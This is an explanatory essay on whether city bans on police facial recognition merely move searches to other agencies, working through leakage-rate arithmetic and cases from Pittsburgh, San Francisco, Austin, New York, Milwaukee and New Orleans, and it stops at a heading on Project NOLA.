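# Does restricting AI uses in one jurisdiction just move them elsewhere?

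## What it means for a restricted use to move elsewhere

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only within one jurisdiction. A city council can forbid its own police to use facial recognition, but it has no say over the police in the next county. A national regulator can block a chatbot, but it has little say over people who log in from abroad. A restriction may therefore end a use of AI, or it may only change who does it and where. Economists who study pollution rules call the second result leakage. Criminologists, who have long asked whether police crackdowns just move crime nearby, call it displacement.

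In September 2020, Pittsburgh's city council voted on a bill to restrict facial recognition, software that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the bill but ridiculed it. Davidson (2020), in *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*, quoted him calling it a "Pinocchio bill" and little more than "window dressing". He was complaining about the Pennsylvania Justice Network (JNET), which the bill did not cover. JNET is a state system that is open to every police agency in Pennsylvania and can search driver's license and prison photographs by face. According to PublicSource, a local newsroom, Pittsburgh's police had used it that June to identify a suspect after a Black Lives Matter protest, despite a written policy that the bureau did not use facial recognition. The law requires the council's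 approval before the city acquires or uses the technology, rather than banning it, and the public safety director can waive that requirement for up to 90 days in an emergency.

Burgess was right about what the bill didn't restrict, but it is much less clear that anything moved. A law can push a use out of a city only if it reduces that use there. The Pittsburgh police owned no facial recognition software before the vote, so the law had no in-house searches to cut, and the searches through the state were already going on.

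### Measuring what moves

Leakage, strictly, is activity that rises outside a rule's reach because the rule reduced it inside. The usual measure comes from climate policy. The United Nations' climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction within them. The same fraction works for any restricted activity:

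leakage rate = rise outside ÷ fall inside

At 0% nothing moved. At 100% the rule changed only the location.

Suppose a police department runs 100 facial recognition searches a year. The city bans them, and the department's own searches fall to 0. Some officers then ask a partner agency to run searches for them. A partner agency is a government body outside the restriction that shares tools or results with one inside it. Its searches for these officers rise from 0 to 20, so the leakage rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, and the net fall is 80 searches. Finding those 20 searches would prove that the ban leaks, but not that it failed. Counting only the department's own searches would give a fall of 100, which overstates the ban's effect by a quarter.

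The leakage rate can be negative, because activity outside can also fall if neighbors copy the rule or lose interest in the practice. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. An example table in *Assessing Displacement*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, shows both displacement and diffusion. Crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the targeted area, rise from 100 to 150 in one nearby area and fall from 75 to 50 in another. The net rise of 25 outside the targeted area offsets a quarter of the fall inside it, so leakage is 25% and the total falls by 75.

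A moved search may do more or less harm than the one it replaced, though the example has so far counted them equally. The center's companion guide, *Defining Displacement*, calls displacement "benign" when the displaced activity does less harm than the original and "malign" when it does more. Suppose that each moved search does *h* times the harm of the one it replaced. The ban in the example then removes 100 units of harm and adds back 20*h*. If the partner agency has a trained analyst who throws out weak matches, *h* might be one half, and the net gain is 90. If *h* is 2, the gain is 60. If *h* is 5, the gain is zero, and above that the ban increases total harm. The break-even value of *h* is 1 divided by the leakage rate, so a ban that leaks 50% breaks even when moved searches are twice as harmful as the old ones.

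There are two reasons to worry about *h* in this field. Clearview AI sells police a search engine over billions of photographs scraped from the internet. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, warned customers that passing results to people without training "may lead to higher chances of mistakes in these investigations" (MacMillan, Washington Post, 2024). A borrowed search may also leave no record in the borrowing department's files, which makes an error harder for a defense lawyer to find.

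The other difficulty is deciding what to measure the fall and the rise against. A later IPCC definition, reproduced in the biodiversity panel IPBES's glossary entry for *leakage effect*, measures the reduction "relative to a baseline", meaning what would have happened without the rule. This can change the answer a good deal. Suppose that in a similar city with no ban, the department's own searches grew from 100 to 120 over the same period and partner searches grew from 0 to 10. If the first city would have followed the same path, its ban prevented 120 searches and caused only 10 of the 20 partner searches. Leakage is then 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%, compared with 20% under the simple before-and-after count.

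*Assessing Displacement* recommends counting the activity before and after a restriction in at least three places: where the rule applies, where the activity could plausibly move, and a comparison area the rule does not affect. The guide also warns against drawing the second area too wide, because a real rise would then be hard to detect in the larger total. For a ban on police use, the second area is probably the set of agencies a detective would think of asking for help, however far away they are.

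Research on crime mostly contradicts the pessimistic view that prevention just moves crime elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarizes a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations, which together checked for displacement 572 times. They found displacement in 26% of those checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a full comparison, less crime tended to move to other places than was prevented.

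That record is a good reason to distrust the claim that a banned activity always moves to a neighboring jurisdiction, but it may not apply to police officers. The guide attributes displacement to motivation, familiarity and opportunity. A casual shoplifter, for example, will not cross town just because the local market has improved its security. A detective with an unsolved robbery, however, is strongly motivated, knows people in the neighboring department, and only has to send an email. The guide also cautions that displacement can go unseen when it enters a jurisdiction that yields no data, and that caution fully applies here.

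### Routes and outcomes

A restricted use can move in four main ways. Another public agency may take it over, as the state does for Pittsburgh. A private supplier may take it over, as when a store runs facial recognition on its own cameras and gives the police a name. A firm may relocate, as when a company that tests self-driving cars moves its fleet to a more welcoming state. Or users may stay where they are but appear to connect from elsewhere, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN) to reach a website their country has blocked. These moves vary widely in difficulty. Sending a photograph to a colleague takes little effort, while moving a fleet means finding garages, staff and streets that the cars can handle, so there is no reason to expect a single leakage rate for all AI regulation.

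A restricted use may move elsewhere, but it may also stop because nobody cares enough to find a way around the rule. A firm may withhold a product where the rule applies and keep offering it unchanged everywhere else, which is called geographic exclusion. People inside the border then lose the product, but no activity has moved across it. The rule may also spread, if other governments adopt it or firms comply with it where they are not required to.

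Leakage is also different from some things that can look like it in a newspaper report, such as breaking the rule. Austin's city council barred city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, except in emergencies that the city manager approves. Austin officers who asked a neighboring town for searches without that approval broke the rule, even though the town was free to run them. Better enforcement could stop such requests without changing the rule.

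Exemption is different again because lawmakers chose to let the use continue. Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17 to 2 in 2020 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition or information derived from it, but the ordinance allows police to use it in human trafficking cases, as The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) reported. Exemptions for searches run by outside agencies or individuals are common. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 local bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials acknowledged that loopholes effectively let police receive facial recognition results from outside. Pittsburgh was one, because its ban exempts any database or technology that another government entity runs.

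People can disagree about whether a use is exempt from a restriction or violates it. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief told The Markup that the department could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) read the same ordinance as forbidding this, because it bars the city from spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time. A researcher counting leakage in Northampton would first have to decide which reading is correct.

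Substitution is a switch to another tool in the same place. A police department that gives up facial recognition may use license plate readers more, or circulate a photograph and ask whether any officer recognizes the person. Criminologists would call this tactical displacement. It matters for judging whether residents are better off, but it should not be counted in the numerator of a leakage rate for facial recognition.

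### How a facial recognition search works

A facial recognition search begins with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software converts the face into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers already computed for every face in a database, or gallery. The gallery's contents depend on who runs the system. The New York police department's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy describes a collection of arrest and parole photographs, while Clearview's gallery comes largely from social media. In an investigation, the software returns the candidates with the highest similarity scores, as the Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) explains, and a person decides whether any of them is the suspect. A blurred probe image or a careless reviewer can cause an error. Police treat a match as a lead, and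 in most places prosecutors need not tell the defendant about it, MacMillan found. Live systems instead use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time.

A face recognition search is easy to hand over because the photograph, the gallery, the software and the reviewer can each be in a different building. Only a name or a picture has to come back, which lawyers call derived information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that favors bans, points out that many local police agencies run no system of their own and turn to state agencies, the FBI or fusion centers, the offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. A law that covers the software but not the results may therefore have little effect on these local agencies. The ordinance in Berkeley, California, covers both. City staff may not "obtain, retain, request,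 access, or use" either the technology or any information from it, and they must log any they receive by accident. That log is one of the few records that could be used to count borrowed results.

### The record of US bans

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors made it the first US city to bar its police and other departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). When Boston followed in June 2020, ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020) listed five other Massachusetts communities that had passed bans within a year: Springfield, Cambridge, Northampton, Brookline and Somerville. EFF counted at least 16 more municipalities with bans in the three years after San Francisco's vote. Councils copying one another is the simplest kind of spread, and it affects leakage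 because each new ban can remove a neighboring police force that officers might have asked to run a search.

The movement to ban facial recognition then stalled. There were roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023, according to *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Virginia banned most local police use in 2021 but replaced the ban a year later with guidelines that allow broad use, according to the same site's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. New Orleans also reversed its ban. In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans on police use in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont.

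These totals are not directly comparable because there is no agreed test of what counts as a ban. The Markup included Pittsburgh, whose law only requires the council's permission. State counts have the same problem. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, found fifteen states with limits on police use at the end of 2024. The latest count available in 2026, the Security Industry Association's guide of December 2025, lists 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on facial recognition. Because the guide includes laws that only set conditions, the 23 should not be read as two more bans than in 2024.

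Newer efforts target users that the first bans missed. In May 2026, Syracuse, New York, passed a local law against biometric surveillance by businesses (WRVO, *Syracuse lawmakers vote unanimously to ban use of biometric technology by businesses*, 2026). Portland, Oregon, had already covered stores and restaurants in 2020. A store that may not run the software has no match to pass to the police, so these laws can also limit what police get through private businesses. The *Face Surveillance & Biometrics* page of the privacy group EPIC lists a September 2026 U.S. Senate bill to stop government use, which would cover agencies that cities cannot regulate.

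Milwaukee's police, unusually, borrowed facial recognition searches from other agencies before the city had a ban rather than after. In April 2025 the department proposed to give a company called Biometrica 2.5 million booking photographs in exchange for facial recognition software. While arguing for the deal, it admitted that it had been sending search requests to other agencies for two to three years. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the ACLU of Wisconsin later learned of 18 investigations that used searches by neighboring jurisdictions. Those investigations are not evidence of leakage, because there was no ban to cause them. If the city had passed a ban a few years earlier, the same 18 investigations could easily have been taken for proof that the ban had caused leakage.

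The total of 18 is also unreliable. Holmes (2026) reported in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* that the department told the ACLU it did not track such requests in individual investigations, and that its log of uses went back only to 2024. The ACLU also checked 16 cases that the department had cited to city commissions as successes, and in a handful of them the police reports did not mention facial recognition. Without a count of the searches, in total or by year, no one can calculate a leakage rate for Milwaukee, now or later.

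At a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission on February 5, 2026, a commissioner asked whether police were still using borrowed searches, and a police inspector confirmed that they were. The commission could not order a halt because the state legislature had removed its power over police policy. The next day, the department announced that Chief Jeffrey Norman would ban "any and all" use until it had a formal policy. His directive seems to close the route that Pittsburgh's law left open, but a chief can withdraw a directive.

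The county sheriff, who had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, then dropped the plan too. If the city's decision caused that, the restriction spread on a small scale, because a second agency gave up a tool that no rule barred it from using. Mike Carriere, who sits on the sheriff's advisory board, thought the police decision might have had some influence but was "not entirely sure". That spring, both agencies said nothing had changed since February. In September 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice system* (Blake, 2026) found that county prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which investigators had earlier used the technology.

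## San Francisco, Austin and New York: searches run by other agencies

American police were running facial recognition searches for one another well before any city banned the technology. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a report from Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, found that at least one in four state or local police departments could search faces through their own system or another agency's. San Francisco passed the first ban three years later. If another agency runs a search for police in a city with a ban, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the ban moved searches elsewhere. The department may have relied on other agencies before the ban, and Milwaukee's police did so without any ban.

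Those older arrangements also make a ban easier to get around. A detective who can no longer use the software often knows someone who still can, and that person has probably done similar favors before. In San Francisco, a detective could even receive a match that no one had requested.

### San Francisco and its fusion center

In 2020, San Francisco police were looking for someone who had fired a gun illegally. They sent neighboring agencies a crime bulletin with a surveillance camera photo. One recipient was the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), the region's fusion center. Its staff ran the photo through facial recognition software, found a match and sent the match back. A police sergeant pointed out that the department had not asked for the search, as Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained*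 recounts. The department also told The Markup that several officers had recognized the suspect before the match came in.

The city's ordinance did not bind NCRIC, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies. State law didn't prevent the searches either, because at the time it banned facial recognition only in police body cameras. Mike Sena, the center's executive director, told The Markup that his staff searched faces whenever they received an identification request. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he said. Under that practice, a routine bulletin triggers a search, and the officer who sends it can truthfully deny having asked for one.

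The match was less useful once it reached San Francisco, where Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, said his office could not rely on "evidence gathered in violation of that law". The police department said it would not be able to use such identifications in future. Techdirt suggested that the center could easily prevent such searches by flagging bulletins from cities with bans. The center does not seem to have done this. Sena told MacMillan in 2024 that his analysts always send out a lead when they get a hit.

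It is hard to tell whether the ban moved any searches to NCRIC. If NCRIC was already searching the faces in San Francisco's bulletins before the ban, and the police did not send more bulletins afterward, then there was no leakage by this route. If officers began sending bulletins to replace searches they could no longer run, that is leakage, but it would look almost exactly the same from outside.

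Boudin believed something close to the second version. He told MacMillan he had seen evidence that the police commonly sent "be on the lookout" fliers to other Bay Area departments, which might run the photos on their own initiative. He thought this gave the San Francisco police plausible deniability. Evan Sernoffsky, a police spokesman, called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the department did this routinely. Sena's account makes Boudin's mechanism believable, because at least one agency did search such photos without being asked, but it doesn't show how often this happened or what the officers intended.

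Police in distant cities can also run searches in response to a public appeal. When the FBI posted photos of people who had stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the Miami police assigned two detectives to run the faces through Clearview, The Markup reported.

San Francisco's explicit requests are better documented. The police must tell the Board of Supervisors every year how they have used surveillance technology, and in 2023 they listed five searches they had asked outside agencies to run. According to MacMillan, two officers asked a fusion center to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighboring Daly City about a stabbing suspect. None of the five searches produced a match.

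Sernoffsky conceded that the requests to outside agencies had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorized them. The city imposed no penalty. The department's internal investigators examined all five incidents, but Sernoffsky would not say whether anyone faced discipline, because that is a personnel matter. Brian Hofer, who runs the surveillance watchdog Secure Justice, accused the department of "not taking the facial recognition ban seriously".

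Hofer has a point about the missing penalty. Still, two officers are very few in a force of roughly 2,000, and the city only knows about them because it required the police to report on themselves. The 2020 gun case cannot be among the five listed, because that search did produce a match. San Francisco's official record therefore includes what officers asked for but not what other agencies sent them unprompted, which is the route Boudin was worried about.

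### Austin and its contact in Leander

Austin's 2020 resolution covers information obtained from facial recognition as well as the software, which should have made it harder to get around. Officers got around it by emailing the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, after discovering that they had access to Clearview. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers explicitly asked Leander to run photos at least six times, according to documents MacMillan obtained. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results, but it was unclear whether anyone in Austin had asked for them.

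Some of these 13 searches seem to have worked, unlike San Francisco's. "That's him! Thank you very much," an Austin officer replied to one set of photos, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a suspect in an armed convenience store robbery. He said he was innocent. Prosecutors said he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had appeared in an online video in the same clothes, which would support the match.

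Most of the searches went through a single Leander officer, whose name circulated among Austin's police. "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit," one detective wrote to him in December 2022. Arrangements like this are easy to set up but fragile. This one could have ended as soon as that officer changed jobs or his chief told him to stop.

A spokeswoman for Austin's police said neither the department nor the city had ever authorized these uses, and promised a review. Without the city manager's emergency approval, the officers who asked Leander for searches broke the city's rule, as did any who used a match Leander had volunteered.

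That rule did not bind the Leander officer, but he may have come close to breaking one of Clearview's. The company forbids its police customers to share access with anyone outside their agency, and this term, unlike Austin's resolution, applies in Leander. But the term covers access to the software, and the officer didn't need to hand over a password because he ran the searches himself and emailed the results. A city leaves the same gap when it bans the software but not the information obtained with it.

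Clearview made such sharing easy at first by letting customers export search results from the program. In 2023 its chief executive told customers the company would restrict the feature, partly because so much sharing was hurting its business. A department that can get results through another department has less reason to buy Clearview itself. Even after the announcement, the Leander officer appears to have shared images by copying and pasting them into emails instead.

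Clearview's product also gives detectives more agencies to ask for help. A police system built on booking photos can only find people whose photos are in its collection, so a detective would normally want help from an agency with a large one, such as the state. Clearview's customers all search the same huge collection, so a small suburb with a subscription is about as useful to an Austin detective as a big-city department. (The company's settlement of an Illinois lawsuit restricts its sales to private businesses but does not affect most of its sales to police.) Even if a ban spreads to neighboring cities, one remaining Clearview subscriber can be enough to run the searches.

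### Six bans with openings for outside results

Austin's wording was unusually strict. In the six cities where The Markup found openings in 2021, officials described quite different ones:

| City | Who described the opening | What police could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Councilman Ricky Burgess | Software that other police departments run or share |
| Boston | An aide to the ban's author | Facial recognition through other agencies |
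| Alameda, California | An assistant city manager | FBI searches, for example during a crime spree |
| Madison, Wisconsin | A police information officer | Results from businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | A police information officer | Results from other police agencies, but not from businesses |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | The police chief | Results from other agencies and from businesses |

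Boston's ban has language similar to Pittsburgh's exemption for tools that other government bodies run. An aide to Michelle Wu, the councilor who wrote it, confirmed that the city's police may have access to facial recognition through other agencies.

Northampton's chief claimed at least as much freedom, but the ACLU's Chad Marlow said of the law there, "There are no carve-outs." Marlow's argument about staff time seems stronger, though a chief could answer that reading a tip differs from using the technology that produced it. The same email would therefore be lawful in Pittsburgh, disputed in Northampton and a violation in Austin.

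A city may have reasons not to extend its ban to facial recognition results from other agencies. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told The Markup that police can have trouble tracking where their tips come from and making sure that facial recognition played no part. Crockford also feared that police might stop taking a ban seriously if it covered information from other agencies: "we worry there's a slippery slope that they'll just ignore it." Crockford preferred a federal restriction or ban, which would stop most outside agencies from running searches for city police.

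Austin gives this worry some support, because its council wrote the broader rule and some officers ignored it. But there is no count of how often Boston's police used outside results over the same years, so nobody can tell whether the broader rule led to more borrowing or less. Reporters and watchdogs look for borrowing that breaks a rule, because each case is a possible scandal, but they have little reason to count borrowing that is allowed. Cities with strict bans may therefore seem to borrow more than cities with loose ones simply because people have checked.

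### New York's fire marshal

New York City never banned facial recognition, but its police department (NYPD), which has used it since 2011, restricts which photos investigators may search. They compare a probe image with arrest and parole photos, and may search other photos only if senior officials approve it for a specific case. Someone with no arrest or parole photo on file should therefore never appear in the results of an ordinary search.

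NYPD officers previously had access to a much bigger gallery through Clearview. Biometric Update's *NYPD not true blue when it comes to facial recognition transparency* reported that BuzzFeed News had found about 11,000 NYPD searches on Clearview, and that emails from October 2018 to February 2020 showed a close relationship between the department and the company. Officials had earlier denied any formal or informal relationship. Many of the users were outside the specialist team that was supposed to do all the searching. Biometric Update's *NYPD's new facial recognition policy sparks immediate calls for a ban* reported that the department then issued a new policy in March 2020, although it noted that it already had one.

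Four years later, Clearview was used in another NYPD investigation. Detectives were looking for a young man who they said had thrown a rock at a pro-Israeli protester during a confrontation at Columbia University in April 2024. A fire marshal helped them by using the fire department's own access to Clearview, according to a report by the news site The City, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pro-Palestinian protester arrested due to facial recognition tool* (2025).

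The court record includes emails between the marshal and a detective. The Legal Aid Society, the nonprofit that defended the accused man, quotes them in *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter to the city's police inspector general. On June 3, 2024, the marshal wrote that he had run a photo "through our facial" and that it had matched someone who finished high school in 2022. He attached screenshots of the matches and offered to get a driver's license photo if the detective could find a name. The marshal replied "Bingo" when the detective sent back a name, a date of birth and a license number.

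The name belonged to Zuhdi Ahmed, a student. The photos used to identify him showed him at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. None was an arrest or parole photo, so the police policy excludes them from an ordinary search.

### *People v. Zuhdi A.*

Ahmed appeared in court on June 13, 2024, on one misdemeanor and one felony count. Prosecutors moved to drop the felony that September. On June 17, 2025, Judge Valentina Morales of the Manhattan criminal court dismissed the remaining charge, second-degree aggravated harassment.

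The judge dismissed the case under New York's rules on disclosure and trial deadlines. Prosecutors have a limited time to declare themselves ready for trial, and the declaration is valid only if they have first given their evidence to the defense and certified that they have done so. In November 2024 the prosecutors got two more weeks to disclose material from the fire department, but the judge did not stop the speedy-trial clock during that time, according to the ruling published by FindLaw. The prosecutors then certified that they had complied and declared themselves ready.

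Morales found that the prosecutors had not used reasonable diligence to pursue and disclose relevant fire department and police records, according to Internet Cases' summary, *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*. Ahmed's lawyers had complained about missing facial recognition materials and missing records of how someone had altered his license photo, which was used in the lineup that led to his identification. The prosecutors' failures made their certificate invalid, which meant they had never been ready, and by then their time had run out.

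The judge also criticized the search itself. She wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", citing the unauthorized use of Clearview and improper access to license records, among other reasons. But she dismissed the case because of how prosecutors had handled the evidence, and she treated Ahmed's remaining motions as moot. The ruling does not forbid detectives from accepting a match from another agency, and other judges need not follow it because it comes from a trial-level court.

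The case does show that borrowing a search can jeopardize a prosecution where defendants have a legal right to see the evidence. Because the fire marshal helped, a second department held important records, and prosecutors had to find them before a deadline. Where prosecutors don't have to disclose a facial recognition match, a borrowed search carries no such risk. The penalty in New York also fell oddly on the prosecutors, who lost their case over a favor between a marshal and a detective.

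### A second search inside the police department

Jerome Greco, who directs the Legal Aid Society's digital forensics work, told the city council in February 2025 that the fire department had used Clearview, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (2025). In its August letter to the inspector general, Legal Aid asked for an investigation of any methods the police used to circumvent their own policy, including reliance on other city agencies.

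The letter also described what may be a similar workaround within the NYPD. In 2025, a detective investigating a public lewdness case sent a video to the Facial Identification Section, the unit that normally runs searches, and the section found no match. A few hours later, the detective uploaded a possible match. Case records showed that it came from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division.

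The match led to the arrest of Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall. He told CBS New York that police had been looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and his court case continued for some time before it was dismissed, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone on a facial recognition result alone. Both statements can be true of Williams's case, because the police also relied on an identification procedure, which Legal Aid called unduly suggestive.

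Legal Aid Society lawyers did not know how the second unit had found a match where the first had failed. They had reason to believe that the unit sometimes used a photo database belonging to a regional drug enforcement program. If so, some of these searches also went beyond the NYPD's own photos, although the detective never had to contact anyone outside the department.

Searching again after a failed search risks a false match, because the software can return the closest faces it has even when the right person is not in the gallery. Each extra gallery adds more lookalikes but also makes it more likely that the right person is included, so accuracy depends heavily on who reviews the candidates. NYPD policy requires a trained investigator to compare the faces, colleagues to review the choice and a supervisor to approve it. The fire marshal's screenshots went straight to the detective. That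 is some reason to think a search run by another agency does more harm on average than the one it replaces, though a single case can't show how much more.

### The revised policy and the inspector general's report

The NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires the department to publish rules for its surveillance tools. The 2023 version allowed a search of outside photos if the chief of department, the chief of detectives "or" the deputy commissioner for intelligence approved it. The new version changes "or" to "and", so read literally, it requires all three to approve. The policy includes no explanation for the change, which could just be loose drafting.

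Neither wording clearly covers the fire marshal. The section on outside agencies covers searches the NYPD runs for others. Such a request must concern an active criminal investigation, and the department must document it. There is no matching section on searches others run for the NYPD. The general limit on comparing faces with outside photos would apply to those searches only if "use" of the technology includes accepting the results of someone else's use.

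The POST Act has a similar weakness. It applies to surveillance technology "operated by or at the direction of" the police department, as quoted in Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. A marshal who runs a photo at a detective's request is arguably working at the department's direction, but one who volunteers a match, as NCRIC's analysts did in San Francisco, probably is not.

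On November 17, 2026, the inspector general for the NYPD, in the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the policy. It found that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief. The report includes Legal Aid's letter about Williams and the fire marshal. The NYPD said it was reviewing the findings, and Legal Aid said they confirmed its concerns.

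The clearest figure on searches by outside agencies comes from New York, where an NYPD unit made nearly 100 approved requests to Customs and Border Protection to search photo collections outside the department. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, takes this number from Biometric Update's coverage of the report. It also puts the Facial Identification Section's own analyses at about 26,000 in 2025. If both figures cover the same year, the NYPD made fewer than 4 approved requests to the agency for every 1,000 in-house analyses.

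The policy allows these requests, so they are neither leakage nor violations. They suggest that the formal exception is usable, which makes the informal route through the fire department harder to excuse. But a count of approved requests leaves out unapproved favors. The review meant to catch bad matches was also weaker than the policy implies, since thousands of the Intelligence Division's searches went ahead without a supervisor's sign-off.

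Even this much information has become available only fairly recently. The NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022) criticized the police for grouping related tools together in a way that limited public oversight. The NYPD rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations under the act, the Daily Dot reported. One of the rejected recommendations was that the NYPD disclose which outside agencies it shared data with.

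### How much searching moved

The known numbers are small. San Francisco has five requests and one unrequested match, Austin has 13 results, and New York has one well-documented search by a fire marshal. A department with no ban can run far more. New York's 26,000 analyses work out to about 3 a year per 1,000 residents. At that rate Austin, with just under a million people, would run about 3,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 over the 21 months covered by the explicit requests to Leander. Austin's 13 known results are about 0.3% of that total.

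The comparison with New York probably makes Austin's ban look more effective than it was. New York has had a specialist operation since 2011, and there is no reason to assume that Austin would have built one like it. Milwaukee may be a better guide, because its police relied on searches run by other agencies before there was any ban. If Austin would have done the same, its ban prevented no in-house searches, and the emails to Leander might have gone out anyway. The leakage rate would then be undefined, because its denominator, the number of in-house searches prevented, would be zero.

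A second problem is that the 13 are only the searches that came to light. MacMillan traced them to one neighboring department, and Austin's officers may have had other contacts. Police reports seldom help, because investigators rarely mention facial recognition in them. "Police are using it but not saying they are using it," Boudin told MacMillan. In Miami, The Markup noted, arrest reports for protesters whom the police had found with facial recognition referred only to "investigative means".

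The table gives Austin's leakage rate under different guesses about both unknowns, assuming that the ban caused all of the borrowing. The right-hand column shows the rate if only one in ten borrowed searches has become known.

| In-house searches the ban prevented | 13 borrowed searches | 130 borrowed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 13% | 130% |

Every figure in the table is consistent with the known facts. At 0.3%, almost no searches would have moved to other agencies, while at 130% the ban would have increased the total number of searches. The 130% figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that officers sent out more photos than they would have searched themselves, but the emails alone can't rule it out.

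The first column isn't a lower limit either, because leakage includes only the requests that the ban caused. Austin's police asked other agencies for at least 13 searches. If they would have requested 10 of those without a ban, only 3 count as leakage, and each rate in the column falls by about three quarters. Estimating leakage would require counts of both kinds of search from before the ban, which MacMillan does not give for Austin or San Francisco.

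New York comes closest to having a baseline, because there is a figure for police use of Clearview before the 2020 policy. If the policy ended that use, as many as 11,000 searches stopped, although the count covers an uncertain period and some officers may have lost interest anyway. The number of searches that fire marshals ran for detectives afterward is unknown. One such search is confirmed, and it came out only because a defendant's lawyers fought for the records. Legal Aid has since sued the fire department for withholding other records of its facial recognition use (Legal Aid Society, *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records*).

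## New Orleans: alerts from a private camera network

In San Francisco, Austin and New York, the outsiders who ran searches for the police worked for other public agencies, but in New Orleans they worked for a private nonprofit. The nonprofit searched photos on request and also used its cameras to look for wanted people on the streets and alert officers to their locations.

By then, New Orleans police had been getting facial recognition results through Louisiana's fusion center for years. *Neighborhoods Watched*, an investigation by the local newsroom The Lens, recounts that city officials spent more than two years assuring the public that they did not use facial recognition. In November 2020, the police department admitted that detectives had used it since at least 2018. It defended the earlier denials by saying that the city didn't own the software. Bruce Hamilton, a former ACLU lawyer,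 called this "a distinction without a difference".

### From a ban to limited permission

A month later, the city council voted 6 to 1 to ban facial recognition and information derived from it, which should have ended the requests to the state. But The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* pointed out a clause that let the city use facial recognition evidence if no city official had produced it, asked for it or known about it. Councilman Eugene Green later said this meant investigators could use information "if it was dropped into their lap", according to Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*.

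The ban lasted less than two years. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in July 2022, with killings at levels last seen in the mid-2000s, the council voted 4 to 2 for an ordinance by Green that let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes. Under the new rules, a detective had to try other ways of identifying a suspect, get a supervisor's approval and send a still image to the fusion center. The center returned a match only if at least two trained examiners agreed on it. The rules also barred police from using the technology as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public.

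Two weeks later the council required quarterly reports on how often police asked for searches and what came of them. According to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, it dropped a plan to make detectives get a judge's approval because the judges said they did not understand the technology well enough. ACLU of Louisiana's *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* had already warned that the July ordinance did not ensure that the public would find out if police broke the rules.

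The ordinance also let investigators request facial recognition evidence from a third party for a specific case, and use such evidence when someone volunteered it, according to *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* from ASIS, an association of security professionals.

A federal audit found that officers made 19 requests through the official route in 2023, and only one produced a helpful match. Several investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because the answers were slow and rarely useful.

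### How Project NOLA worked

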